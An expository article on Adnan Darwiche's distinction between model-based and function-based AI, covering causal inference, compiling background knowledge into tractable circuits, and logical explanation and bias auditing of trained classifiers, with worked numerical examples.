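# Adnan Darwiche on models, logic and learned functions in AI

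## Models and functions: the 2018 argument

Adnan Darwiche is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He directs the Automated Reasoning Group there, which works on symbolic and probabilistic reasoning and their uses in machine learning. According to ELLIIT's profile *Adnan Darwiche*, he also wrote a textbook on Bayesian networks and was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

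In October 2018, Darwiche's essay "Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?" appeared on the cover of *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, as UCLA's engineering school noted in *Whereto AI?* (2018). Darwiche wanted to explain how neural networks had, within a few years, become good at recognising speech and images, which AI researchers had struggled with for decades. He divided AI into a model-based and a function-based approach. His later work on combining the two, and on using logic to examine learned systems, starts from this division.

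### The two approaches

A program that finds the dogs and hats in a photograph can be built with a model-based or a function-based approach. In the model-based approach, the designers represent knowledge about dogs, hats and other things, and the program reasons with that knowledge to reach an answer. The main tools are logic and probability, and the founders of AI had roughly this plan in mind. In the function-based approach, the designers collect labelled photographs and fit a function that maps pixels to labels. The function must have a form that a computer can evaluate efficiently, so that getting the answer takes no reasoning. The main tool is the neural network. Darwiche regarded fitting a neural network as a much larger version of fitting a simple curve to measurements, as many students have done in a physics lab.

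Both approaches can involve learning. Darwiche (2017), in the first public draft of *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, pointed out that a model's numbers, and even its structure, can be learned from data. Getting an answer from the learned model may still require hard reasoning, whereas a fitted function needs only a quick evaluation. A few months earlier, in the slides of *On Model-Based vs Model-Blind Approaches to Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he had introduced the function-based approach under the blunter name "model-blind".

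Darwiche illustrates the difference between a good enough function and a model with a contraption in which someone blows air into a balloon, which raises a lever resting on top of it. Given enough paired readings of air in and lever position out, one can fit a function that predicts the lever's position, and for some purposes that is enough. But the function does not capture the mechanism, so it does not help explain why the lever fails to rise in proportion to the air, or work out what would happen if someone pinched the balloon. Darwiche argued that the function may become extremely large if one keeps adding inputs to cover cases such as pinching, a leak or a weight on the lever.

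To support this point, he cited his UCLA colleague Judea Pearl, who in *The Book of Why* compared navigating by a map with following a list of left and right turns. When a road is closed, someone with the map can reason out another route. No list of bounded length could cover every combination of closures in advance.

The 2018 article also uses the example of a function that predicts whether a smoke alarm will sound from many inputs, including fire. An explanation of its prediction can point to fire, because in the data the alarm sounded soon after fires, but this doesn't show whether fire triggers the alarm through smoke or heat. If it is smoke, a guest who lights a cigarette may set off the alarm with no fire in the house. People can work this out without ever having seen a smoker, and so can a program that reasons with a suitable model. To get the same conclusion from a learned function,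 its designers would have to add the causal knowledge missing from the data by hand, by making smoke an input, training on cases with smokers or other sources of smoke, and ensuring that smoke mediates between fire and alarm.

### Three kinds of causal question

A Bayesian network is a standard example of a model in Darwiche's sense. It consists of a graph, whose arrows one can often read as direct causes, and a table for each variable with its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Darwiche's 2010 review *Bayesian Networks* describes one with six yes-or-no variables, including fire, smoke, tampering and an alarm. In one table, the probability that the alarm sounds given a fire and no tampering is 0.99. Together the graph and the tables determine the probability of each of the 64 combinations of values, and from these one can compute the probability of any event the variables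 can describe.

So one can use the same network for many questions, reasoning forward from a fire to the alarm or backward from the alarm to its cause. If the alarm has gone off and someone then sees smoke, fire becomes more likely and tampering less likely, since fire would explain the alarm. A function fitted to predict the alarm would cover only the forward question. In response to Darwiche's argument, the computer scientist Dan Roth told him that one can usually only estimate the outputs with a learned function, whereas one can answer further queries by reasoning with a learned model.

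Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which the short UCLA note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* illustrates with everyday examples. *Association* concerns what one observation tells us about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. *Intervention* concerns the effect of an action, such as doubling the price. Past sales alone cannot show this effect, because customers may behave differently under the new price. A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened had something been different, given what did happen, such as whether my headache would have gone without the aspirin. Any Bayesian network can be used for association. For interventions, the arrows must run from causes to effects, and two networks can represent the same probabilities even if only one has its arrows in the causal direction. Counterfactuals can also require the causal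 mechanisms themselves.

A causal model supplies those mechanisms. It has a function for each observed variable, which determines the variable's value from other variables and unobserved background factors, and it assigns probabilities to the background factors. Models therefore also contain functions in the mathematical sense, but each one represents a separate mechanism, so one can replace it without changing the others. To represent an intervention such as giving everyone a drug, one replaces the mechanism that decides who gets the drug with the constant "yes".

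In *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits*, Darwiche (2022) works through an invented medical example from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020). A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these, 95 percent have hypertension, and nobody else does. In 90 percent of cases, doctors treat the patients with hypertension and leave the rest untreated; in the other 10 percent, they do the reverse. A treated patient survives if resistant and dies otherwise. Without treatment, survival depends on resistance and one other background factor, so that 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive.

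If everyone received the drug, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody did. At the level of association, however, the drug looks highly effective, since 74 percent of treated patients survive and only 32 percent of untreated patients do. This is because doctors mostly treat people with hypertension, who are all resistant, so the treated group was unusually robust to begin with. A function fitted to the patient records could therefore predict survival accurately and still mislead anyone who used it to choose a policy.

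Now take a patient who went untreated and died. Would treatment have saved this person? The four background factors have sixteen possible combinations, and four of them lead to an untreated death. Two of the four differ only in a factor that has no effect on patients without resistance, so they share a row here:

| Untreated patient who died | Probability | Outcome if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Not resistant, no hypertension | 0.4725 | Dies |
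| Resistant, no hypertension | 0.003375 | Survives |
| Resistant, with hypertension, untreated against usual practice | 0.007125 | Survives |

The probabilities in the table add up to 0.4830, and the two rows in which treatment works add up to 0.0105. The answer is 0.0105/0.4830, or about 0.022. Treatment would have saved roughly one in 46 of these patients.

This calculation uses every part of the model. The background probabilities weight each case, and the mechanisms for hypertension and treatment determine who went untreated. The calculation applies the survival mechanism twice, first to find who died and then, with treatment switched to "yes", to find who would have lived. The background factors must keep the same values in both steps because the question is about the same patient.

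Bareinboim and colleagues note that no experiment could measure the figure directly, because nobody can revive the dead and treat them. Data can narrow the range, however. A trial would show that 0.25 of the population would survive if treated, and treated survivors make up 0.215 of the population in the records. The remaining 0.035 must be people who went untreated and would have survived with treatment. If the data cover only treatment and survival, anywhere from none to all of these people could have died, so the answer could be anywhere from zero to about 7 percent. The survival mechanism identifies them as the untreated resistant patients, 30 percent of whom die, so 0.0105 of the population died untreated but would have survived with treatment.

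This precision requires someone to supply the mechanisms, which are stipulated in this example. Darwiche writes that in practice a fully specified causal model may not be available, and that researchers more commonly have a causal graph and some observations. With those they can answer some questions about interventions but not others. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels undetermined. More data of the same kind will therefore not replace a missing causal assumption.

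### Why functions succeeded

Darwiche started from the premise that any behaviour, intelligent or not, amounts to a function from what an agent senses to what it thinks or does. In general, that function could be unbounded in size, since an agent's whole life history may affect what it does next. The practical questions are whether the function for a given task is compact enough to store and evaluate efficiently, and whether we can learn it from examples.

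For some tasks the answer to both questions had turned out to be yes, and Darwiche gave three reasons. The first was that researchers had become better at fitting functions, thanks to more labelled data, more computing power and better statistical and optimisation techniques. The second was that they had found a class of useful tasks, including recognising objects in some kinds of images, whose functions are compact. He considered this the real discovery, and thought it revealed more about the tasks and the structure of the world than about neural networks. Textbooks had said for decades that neural networks could represent any relation between inputs and outputs. Some colleagues objected that he had given too little credit to advances in training methods. He replied that he had counted them among the improvements in fitting, and that calling them a new theory of the mind would mislead people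 about what might come next.

His remaining reason was that the measures of success had become easier, which he called "moving the goalposts" in the 2017 draft. Early researchers in machine translation wanted programs that understood a text before translating it, for uses such as government intelligence, where a mistake could set off a political crisis. They measured how far a system fell short of 100 percent accuracy, whereas someone reading a foreign web page is content with the gist and in effect measures how far the system is above zero. Mistakes were also tolerable in speech systems, which could pass a confused caller to a human operator, and in cameras, which merely took a blurred picture when they failed to find a face. Darwiche supported this part of the argument with examples rather than measurements, so it is an interpretation of history. The change matters to him because success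 on an easier version of a task is weak evidence about the harder one.

The phrase "animal-like abilities" in the title comes from the same line of thought. Darwiche noted, following Pearl, that eagles see better than any laboratory system and cats navigate better than self-driving cars, yet neither animal has human intelligence. One listener answered that no animal plays Go, a board game at which the program AlphaGo had beaten the world champion in 2016. Darwiche replied that AlphaGo combined two neural networks with established techniques, including game-tree search and learning from self-play. It was not a single function fitted to map board positions to moves, and he did not know whether a compact function of that kind could compete.

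He also left open the wider question of which cognitive tasks have functions that are compact enough, and learnable with the data, computing power and methods one could expect in 10 to 20 years. Since fitted functions are approximations, he also questioned whether they would be good enough where mistakes do more harm. He recalled the expert systems of the 1980s, programs built from hand-written rules, which seemed to surpass human specialists until researchers found the limits of their use and funding and enthusiasm collapsed. He feared that the field was again being "bullied by success" into neglecting other methods. He wanted a theory of cognitive functions that would catalogue how large a network each task needs and how hard the function is to learn, like the catalogue that already exists for functions of true-or-false variables. He allowed that functions might come to approximate high-level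 thought as well as perception.

### "Why" questions, safety and fear

Darwiche's case for keeping models applies even if functions keep improving. If a diagnostic system recommends surgery, or a self-driving car kills someone, people need to know why, and courts need the answer to assign blame. In 2017 he wrote that models can be used to answer such questions "but functions cannot". The 2018 article says more cautiously that models are more interpretable and permit a wider class of explanations. He called it useful to explain a function's output by identifying the inputs that mattered, but such explanations help less when the aim is to control something. Knowing that a diet prevents heart disease is less useful than knowing that it does so by lowering cholesterol, because the second fact suggests looking for drugs that lower cholesterol further. Other researchers persuaded him to add safety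 and fairness as reasons for keeping models, since engineers need to reason rigorously about a system's behaviour before they rely on it.

Darwiche was more concerned about AI's everyday effects than about catastrophe. Stephen Hawking had warned that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk had ranked its dangers above those of nuclear weapons. Darwiche answered that recent progress was "nothing close to a breakthrough that justifies worrying about doomsday scenarios". But he thought even limited AI could threaten jobs and safety, as people had once feared cash machines and autopilots would, and he wanted policy and regulation to address this new level of automation. He mentioned Eric Horvitz's proposal to put certain AI systems through trials, as regulators do with drugs, and also suggested proper labelling. Some people had told him that the term "self-driving car" might lead drivers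 to trust the technology too much.

The same draft records an opposing remark by the computer scientist Mike Wellman that if the success of deep learning came as a surprise, other advances may also come suddenly, and people should prepare for them. Darwiche's own account gives this some support, since he argued that nobody yet knew how much functions could achieve. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt both confident forecasts of doom and confident reassurance.

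Darwiche advised researchers to stop treating the two approaches as rivals. AlphaGo had already shown what separate components of both kinds could achieve together, but he wanted a deeper fusion in which each approach helps to build the other. The April 2017 slides end by mentioning that he was then working on functions synthesised from models and data.

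## Building knowledge into learned functions

Later in 2018, *On the Relative Expressiveness of Bayesian and Neural Networks* (Choi, Wang and Darwiche, 2018) defined the fusion Darwiche had called for. The paper uses *integration* for a system, such as AlphaGo, whose components are based on different approaches and work together, and *fusion* for cases where learned functions strengthen a model or a model helps to build a learned function. Its own work concerns learned functions built with the help of a model.

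They started from the puzzling fact that neural networks did better in practice than Bayesian networks that should have had an advantage. Designers can write what they know about a subject into a Bayesian network before training it on labelled examples, while a neural network begins with no knowledge of the subject. Both can be trained by gradient descent, a method of small repeated corrections.

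### Why Bayesian networks fell behind

A question put to a Bayesian network, such as how probable a disease is given some symptoms, amounts to a function that takes evidence and returns a probability. An arithmetic circuit represents this function as a diagram of additions and multiplications. Translating the network into a circuit, which is called compilation, can be slow, but each answer then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Darwiche (2022) explains in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* that the original aim was to compile once and then ask many questions. Circuits later proved useful in machine learning because, like neural networks, they produce an answer in a single forward pass and contain numbers that gradient descent can adjust.

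Take a network with one arrow, from smoke to an alarm. Smoke is present 10 percent of the time, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is smoke and 0.2 if there is none. A camera supplies evidence of smoke as a number λ, where 0 rules smoke out, 1 makes it certain and 0.5 carries no information. The probability that the alarm sounds is then

(0.18 − 0.09λ) / (0.9 − 0.8λ)

This rises from 0.2 at λ = 0, through 0.27 at λ = 0.5, to 0.9 at λ = 1. The numerator and denominator are both linear in λ. With two inputs, each would have the form aλ₁λ₂ + bλ₁ + cλ₂ + d, which is called multilinear because it is linear in each input when the other is fixed. In a Bayesian network of any size, the probability of an event together with the evidence is a multilinear function, and a conditional probability is a quotient of two such functions. With a single input, such a quotient can only rise throughout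 or fall throughout, so training cannot make it follow a curve that rises and then falls.

Neural networks escape this limit through the simple function that each unit applies to the sum of its weighted inputs. A common choice, the ReLU, outputs zero if the sum is negative and otherwise outputs the sum itself. It therefore consists of two straight lines and a test that selects one of them. Without the test, every unit would be linear, and so would the whole network. The test makes a large enough network a universal approximator, meaning that it can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

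Choi and colleagues concluded that a trained Bayesian network may perform worse than a neural network because the function behind the data is not multilinear. This is a sound reason for a gap, but they did not measure how much of the gap it explains. Neural networks had also benefited from far more research on training.

### Adding a test

The remedy was to add a test to Bayesian networks. In a *testing Bayesian network*, some nodes have two candidate distributions instead of one for each state of their parents, together with a threshold. The evidence determines which distribution applies.

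Suppose three observations bear on a hypothesis H, and a node Y should be "yes" exactly when they bring the probability of H up to some threshold t. The testing table for Y is:

| State of the parent | Test on the evidence | Probability of Y if passed | Probability of Y if failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | Probability of H is at least t | 1 | 0 |
| H false | Probability that H is false exceeds 1 − t | 0 | 1 |

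If t is 0.7 and the observations make H 80 percent probable, the first test passes and the second fails, so both rows make Y certain. At 60 percent the results reverse and Y becomes impossible, a jump that an ordinary table could not produce.

Many such jumps combined can approximate any continuous curve. For a curve that climbs from 0 to 1, about 100 testing nodes with different thresholds are enough to keep the error to at most 0.01. The output is the proportion of nodes that have switched on, so it rises in steps of about 0.01 as the input grows. A more involved construction covers curves that also fall and functions of several inputs, so testing Bayesian networks are universal approximators too.

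The theorem assumes that the builder is free to design the network to suit the function. In practice, knowledge of the subject determines the network, and the position of the testing nodes limits which shapes of function it can learn. In the basic version, evidence affects a testing node's choice of table only if it concerns an ancestor of that node.

Choi and colleagues tried the idea on formulas with two inputs. To make gradient descent easier, they used a smooth blend of the two distributions instead of a hard test. With four testing nodes, the compiled circuit closely matched four of five surfaces and failed on the fifth, which had a steep step. An ordinary circuit matched only one of the five. On two wavier surfaces, the fit improved as the number of testing nodes rose from 4 to 8 to 16. These trials show that the added flexibility is usable, but they used no real data.

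The compiled circuit's advantage over a neural network is that training cannot undo the knowledge built into it. If two variables are independent in the model, they remain independent in the circuit, whatever examples it is trained on. Probabilities that the designers already know, including the zeros and ones that express logical rules, stay fixed and do not have to be learned from data.

### Rectangles and digits

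Two years later, in *Supervised Learning with Background Knowledge* (2020), Chen, Choi and Darwiche directly compared compiled circuits with convolutional neural networks, a type of network designed for images. They used ordinary circuits without testing nodes because they knew how the shapes in their images arose.

The images were black and white, 10 by 10 pixels. In one task, the classifier had to find a rectangle among stray black pixels and smaller rectangles, and report whether it was tall or wide, where it began and how large it was. In the other, it had to name a digit placed at random in the image and made of up to seven bars, as on a pocket calculator.

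The researchers supplied three kinds of knowledge. The first was causal structure, such as the fact that a rectangle affects a pixel only by covering its row and column. The second was functional dependencies, where some variables fully determine another. For example, a rectangle's top row and height determine which rows it covers. The third was logical constraints, which rule out impossible combinations. For example, a rectangle that starts in the third row of ten cannot be nine rows tall.

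One circuit contained only the causal structure and another contained all three kinds of knowledge. For the digits, the circuit with structure alone had 48,141 numbers to learn, the circuit with full knowledge had 275 and the convolutional network had 2,802. Their accuracies, each the best of five runs, were:

| Training images (digits) | Structure only | Full knowledge | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
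| 25 | 12.7% | 72.1% | 30.3% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 98.5% | 43.5% |
| 250 | 23.6% | 98.6% | 78.8% |
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| 8,000 | 91.5% | 99.1% | 98.5% |

Full knowledge helped most when examples were scarce, but with only 25 images, the results of the model with full knowledge varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. On this task, the model given only the causal structure did worse than the convolutional network at every training set size.

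The results for rectangles were partly similar. With 250 images, the circuit with full knowledge got the height right 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for the convolutional network. With 8,000 images, the two were nearly equal, at 98.0 and 97.5 percent, and the circuit with structure alone had overtaken both, at 99.2 percent. Its extra free parameters may have let it compensate for the model's simplified treatment of noise. Slightly wrong knowledge can therefore reduce accuracy when there is plenty of data.

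Changes in the noise had a larger effect. After training on 2,000 digit images, most with eight stray pixels, the circuit with full knowledge still recognised 96.1 percent of digits in images with eighteen stray pixels, while the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 87.0 percent. Chen and colleagues then trained on images whose stray pixels came in vertical pairs and tested on images with horizontal pairs. The convolutional network identified rectangle height correctly in 46.8 percent of cases and the circuit in 100.0 percent. When they trained on horizontal pairs and tested on vertical ones, the network distinguished tall rectangles from wide ones in only 66.6 percent of cases and the circuit in 99.8 percent. Guessing would be right about half the time.

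A likely reason is that the circuit treats pixels as independent once the shape is fixed, so it cannot learn the direction of the pairs. The convolutional network can learn the direction and then relies on it, but that pattern disappears in the test. Consistent with this, the circuit with structure alone also beat the convolutional network on the rectangles in this trial.

These results date from 2020 and come from small classifiers trained on at most 8,000 images. They cannot show how today's models, which are trained on vast collections of images and text before being given a new task, would handle the same shapes. The tests also favoured the circuits, since the researchers had written the programs that drew the images and could describe the shapes exactly. The experiments do establish that correct knowledge can replace a great deal of data and can protect a classifier from accidental patterns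 in its training set. Haiying Huang, who had proposed the rectangle model, later returned to the subject with two of the researchers in *Towards an effective practice of learning from data and knowledge* (Chen, Huang and Darwiche, 2024).

### Smaller circuits from unknown mechanisms

Even these tiny images required large circuits. The digit circuit had a size of 62 million with structure alone and 2.3 million with full knowledge. Compilation succeeded only because of a technique that Darwiche had just published in *An Advance on Variable Elimination with Applications to Tensor-Based Computation* (2020). The technique exploits the knowledge that a mechanism is deterministic, even when what it does is unknown.

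To compile a network, one multiplies its probability tables and then sums over the variables that the question does not mention. The trouble is that a table's size grows exponentially with the number of variables in it. Suppose three tables share a variable X: f links it to Y, g to Z and h to W. Summing over X normally requires a combined table over X, Y, Z and W, with sixteen entries if all are yes-or-no variables. But if Y determines X, then

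Σ f(X,Y) g(X,Z) h(X,W) = [Σ f(X,Y) g(X,Z)] × [Σ f(X,Y) h(X,W)]

where each sum runs over the values of X. For any given value of Y, f equals 1 for one value of X and 0 for all others. Each sum therefore has a single surviving term, and the two sides agree. Using f twice does no harm because 1 × 1 is still 1. No table on the right-hand side covers more than three variables, and the argument never needed to say which value of X goes with which value of Y.

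The saving can be enormous in larger graphs. Darwiche describes a family of causal graphs in which one background factor drives n variables, another drives n more, and each of n² further variables depends on one variable from each group. Earlier methods that work without the probabilities take time exponential in n. With n = 30 and yes-or-no variables, they must build a table over at least 32 variables, which has more than four billion entries. The new method never needs more than three variables in a table, and the circuit's size grows in proportion to n², which is as good as one could hope for, since the graph itself has about n² variables.

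The same circuit can be used to find the effect of an intervention, such as giving everyone a drug. One sets the circuit's parameters for the treatment variable to 1, fixes the treatment at "yes" and evaluates the circuit again. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) builds on this work. It compiles a causal graph into a circuit once, and answering each later question about an intervention then takes time linear in the circuit's size.

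### When data settle a causal effect

Fast calculation does not help if the observed data cannot determine the effect of an intervention. A causal effect is *identifiable* if the causal graph and the observed data together determine its value. In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) proved that knowing that a variable is deterministic can make an otherwise unidentifiable effect identifiable.

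One of their examples of such a variable is the legal driving age, which depends on the country. Suppose someone wants to know whether a driving course prevents accidents, and that the driving age influences both who takes the course and who has an accident. The records give each person's country but not the driving age. If the age could vary within a country, it might distort every comparison. If the country fixes it, everyone in the same country faces the same age, and one can compare people with and without the course there. Averaging over countries gives the effect:

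P(accident if everyone takes the course) = Σ P(country) × P(accident | country, course)

Researchers don't need to look up any country's driving age, but their records must include, for each country, both people who took the course and people who didn't. For similar reasons, researchers can sometimes leave a deterministic variable unmeasured, which helps when measuring it is expensive or would invade privacy.

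However, Chen and Darwiche show that determinism adds nothing to identifiability if every deterministic variable has at least one hidden parent. All mechanisms in the previous section's causal models are deterministic, but they typically depend on unobserved background factors, so knowing only that they are deterministic would not help. Determinism can help only if someone knows of a deterministic variable whose causes are all observed.

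*Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche, December 2024), a companion paper, extends the idea to other kinds of knowledge. The test starts with a circuit for the causal effect and uses the available knowledge to simplify it. If the remaining parts can be written using only observed quantities, the effect is identifiable and the circuit yields a formula for it. In one example, the effect is not identifiable in general, but inserting a particular set of observed probabilities reduces the circuit to 0.28, so the effect is 0.28 in every model that fits those observations.

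Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about observations. The method settles every case that do-calculus can if the only assumption is the usual one, that every combination of observed values has some chance of occurring. For richer kinds of knowledge, Chen and Darwiche have no complete procedure and call their work a first step. Their evidence consists of proofs and small constructed graphs, so it does not show how often such knowledge is available in real studies.

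### Who supplies the knowledge?

All of this work depends on someone supplying correct knowledge, and the image tasks were small. Chen and colleagues raised both problems when they asked why so few people used their approach. They called acquiring accurate models a "profound" barrier. They partly addressed it with the testing Bayesian network, which can make up for some missing arrows or variables by switching tables, but they described this as an initial treatment.

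They counted compilation as another profound barrier. With full knowledge they could compile a circuit for rectangles in images of 30 by 30 pixels, but its size was 681 million and they could not train it effectively on their processor. They did train circuits for images of 20 by 20 pixels, still far smaller than an ordinary photograph, with accuracy above 99 percent when the type of noise changed. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) still calls general probabilistic inference "a computational nightmare", and presents circuits as a way around it, provided their structure is restricted.

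Recent work reduces how much knowledge people have to supply. In a traffic-scene example from AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), people supply only rules, such as that a light cannot be red and green at once or that anyone crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The neural network still learns to recognise the objects from data, and the rules make its answers more consistent. Writing such rules is much easier than describing how a street produces an image.

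Medicine suits fuller models better, because patient data are often scarce and experts know a good deal. *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, from 2025, gives healthcare as an example and proposes a way to combine several kinds of expert knowledge when training a circuit. It also observes that research on these circuits has concentrated on learning from data and often neglected knowledge. So five years after the experiments with rectangles and digits, the practice that Chen and colleagues hoped for was still uncommon, even among people who worked on circuits.

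The objection is strongest for tasks like recognising a dog in a photograph, where nobody can write down how the pixels arise. It is weaker where the rules are known and examples are few, or where a mistake would be serious enough to justify the effort of building a model.

### Training researchers in both traditions

Gaps in researchers' knowledge are part of the difficulty. Choi and colleagues complained that somewhat separate communities had developed logic, probabilistic models and neural networks, and that this had led to too little fusion of the three. In his 2017 draft, Darwiche had noted that fitting functions comes easily to anyone with a broad engineering background, and worried that people were using the tool more than they were thinking about it.

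He returned to the subject in a talk on AI education. According to a viewer's notes, *On AI Education*, he described how the field moved from its roots in computer science to statistics and optimisation, and then to neural-network research that is mostly engineering. He thought that researchers' backgrounds were becoming diluted, and that the next generation would need skills in logic and a solid education in computer science.

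Chen and colleagues pointed out that compiled circuits are larger and deeper than the neural networks used for the same tasks and do more computation per learned parameter, so the usual advice on gradient descent does not directly apply. They urged their fellow model-based researchers to close this "know-how gap" through a broad and sustained effort.

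## Using logic to examine what a machine has learned

Tractable circuits are useful both before and after training. Compiling a trained classifier into a circuit lets one work out why it made a decision and what would reverse it. In *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, Darwiche (2020) counted this as one of logic's three current roles in AI. Another is computation. One can restate many hard problems, including common questions about Bayesian networks, as questions about a formula of true-or-false variables, and answer them by compiling the formula. The third is learning from data and knowledge together, as in the experiments with rectangles and digits.

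In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed that programs should represent knowledge in logic and draw conclusions by deduction. Darwiche conceded that this role for logic "has now been surpassed", although textbooks still present it as the main one. He also granted that purely symbolic descriptions of the world had proved brittle in key applications.

A trained classifier is much easier to describe than the world. A logical formula can state its behaviour exactly if its inputs and outputs are discrete, because it then has a finite number of possible inputs and gives each a definite answer. Darwiche therefore regarded learned systems more as a new subject for logical and causal reasoning than as a competitor to it. Causal reasoning applies because a classifier's internal mechanisms produce its decisions, even if it has learned nothing about causes in the outside world. Researchers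 can read all the mechanisms of a neural network from its structure and weights, whereas they rarely know every mechanism behind a patient's survival.

### From classifier to circuit

Suppose a Bayesian network classifier uses a blood test, a urine test and a scan to decide whether a patient is pregnant. It computes the probability of pregnancy and answers yes if this is at least 0.90. Darwiche's (2023) tutorial *Logic for Explainable AI* explains how to turn this calculation into a flowchart of tests.

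Before any test, this classifier's probability is 0.87, but any starting value from 0.684 to 0.970 would lead to the same decisions on all eight combinations of results. The probability is 0.948 after a positive urine test and a negative blood test, and 0.924 after the opposite results. In both cases the scan result then determines the decision in the same way, so the two branches of the flowchart can share their last step, which helps keep the flowchart small.

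In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) considered only neural networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. One of their examples outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. This happens exactly when A and B are both 1, or when at least one of them is 1 and C is 0. This logical rule can replace the unit without changing any output. Connecting the rules in the same way as the units gives a circuit for the whole network, which can then be compiled into a tractable circuit.

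### Sufficient and necessary reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of an input's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Darwiche illustrates the idea with the function

f = (A or not C) and (B or C) and (A or B)

and the input in which A and B are true and C is false. All three brackets are true, so f outputs 1. If A and B stay true, the brackets remain true whatever happens to C, so "A and B" is a sufficient reason. "B and not C" is another, because with those two facts fixed, A no longer matters. No single fact is enough. "A and C" would also guarantee an output of 1, but it can't explain this decision, because C is false here.

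Combining the two sufficient reasons gives what Darwiche calls the *complete reason*, which is B and (A or not C). It shows that one can reverse the decision by making B false, or by making A false and C true together. Changing only A or only C has no effect. The conditions "B" and "A or not C" are the *necessary reasons*, which the input must satisfy for the decision to remain guaranteed.

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them may be hopeless. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, found a way to get the complete reason without listing them. The function f amounts to "if C then A, otherwise B", or in symbols:

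(C and A) or (not C and B)

The first step is to add "A and B", the condition under which both branches give 1. This leaves the function unchanged, since one branch or the other already covers every such case. The second step is to delete whatever contradicts the input, here the part containing C. What remains is

(not C and B) or (A and B)

which is the complete reason. Without the first step, the method would have missed "A and B". On a suitable circuit, both steps take time proportional to its size.

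Features with more than two values need more care. Darwiche's 2023 tutorial describes a classifier for an unnamed disease and a patient, Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Its decision for her is yes. Diabetes with excess weight is one sufficient reason, and diabetes with blood type A is another. The necessary reasons are "diabetes" and "overweight or type A". Violating the second requires changing both her weight category and her blood type. Only three of the six ways to do so reverse the decision. For example, changing her to underweight with type O reverses it, but changing her to underweight with type AB does not.

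Darwiche and his colleague Chunxi Ji had recently developed more general reasons that refer to sets of values. For Lara, one of them is "overweight, or type A, B or AB". Violating it means giving her type O blood and making her either underweight or normal weight, and either combination reverses the decision. Every violation of a general necessary reason is guaranteed to reverse the decision.

### A fair decision from a biased classifier

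Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, could reverse it. A classifier is biased if it would make at least one biased decision. They proved that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.

In an admissions example from Darwiche, the protected feature is whether an applicant comes from a rich hometown. The classifier admits Robin, and there are five sufficient reasons for this decision. Two of them don't include the hometown, and either one guarantees admission wherever Robin comes from, so the decision is unbiased. The classifier is still biased, because the other three reasons include the hometown. All four sufficient reasons for admitting Scott include the hometown, so the decision to admit him is biased. The classifier would have rejected him if he had not come from a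 rich hometown.

An unbiased decision can expose a biased classifier, as a simpler example from Darwiche and Hirth shows. This classifier admits people with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission is unbiased because "good grades and exam" is a sufficient reason for it. "Good grades and rich hometown" is another sufficient reason. Because it is minimal, good grades alone do not guarantee admission, so the classifier must reject someone who has good grades but would get in if they came from a rich hometown. One such applicant is Nancy, who has good grades but failed the exam and comes from a poorer town. The classifier rejects her but admits Heather, who differs from her only in hometown.

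An auditor could therefore discover a classifier's bias from one fair decision, without searching for a pair like Nancy and Heather. But the test covers only features listed as protected. If a classifier never receives an applicant's ethnicity but relies on a postcode that largely reveals it, the test will detect no bias unless the auditor also lists the postcode.

### Three pixels out of 256

In April 2020, Shi and colleagues applied these methods to small convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. One network distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74 percent accuracy. For one image of a 0, they found a sufficient reason made up of three white pixels. If those three stayed white, the network would classify the image as 0 whatever the other 253 pixels were.

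The researchers then filled in the other pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They concluded that it had learned only which pixels best separated the training images, not the conceptual difference between the digits. Its high accuracy on test images had not revealed this.

They also measured robustness, the smallest number of pixels one must flip to reverse a decision. Two networks that distinguished 1 from 2 had the same architecture and differed only in the random seed used in training:

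| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 flips | 3.62 flips |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 flips | 2.61 flips |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 flips | 13 flips |

There are 2²⁵⁶ possible images, far too many to check one by one. The researchers used the circuit to find the set of images that keep their label after any single pixel flip, then the subset that keep it after any two flips, and so on, counting each set without listing its members. A program that searches for a single counterexample can measure the robustness of one image, but calculating the average over all images requires counting.

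Almost all of the possible images look like random noise, so the averages for test images are a better guide to practical use. These averages differ between the networks in the same direction, but by less. Still, changing a single pixel in some real digits was enough to make Network 2 give the wrong answer.

### Taking the case to wider audiences

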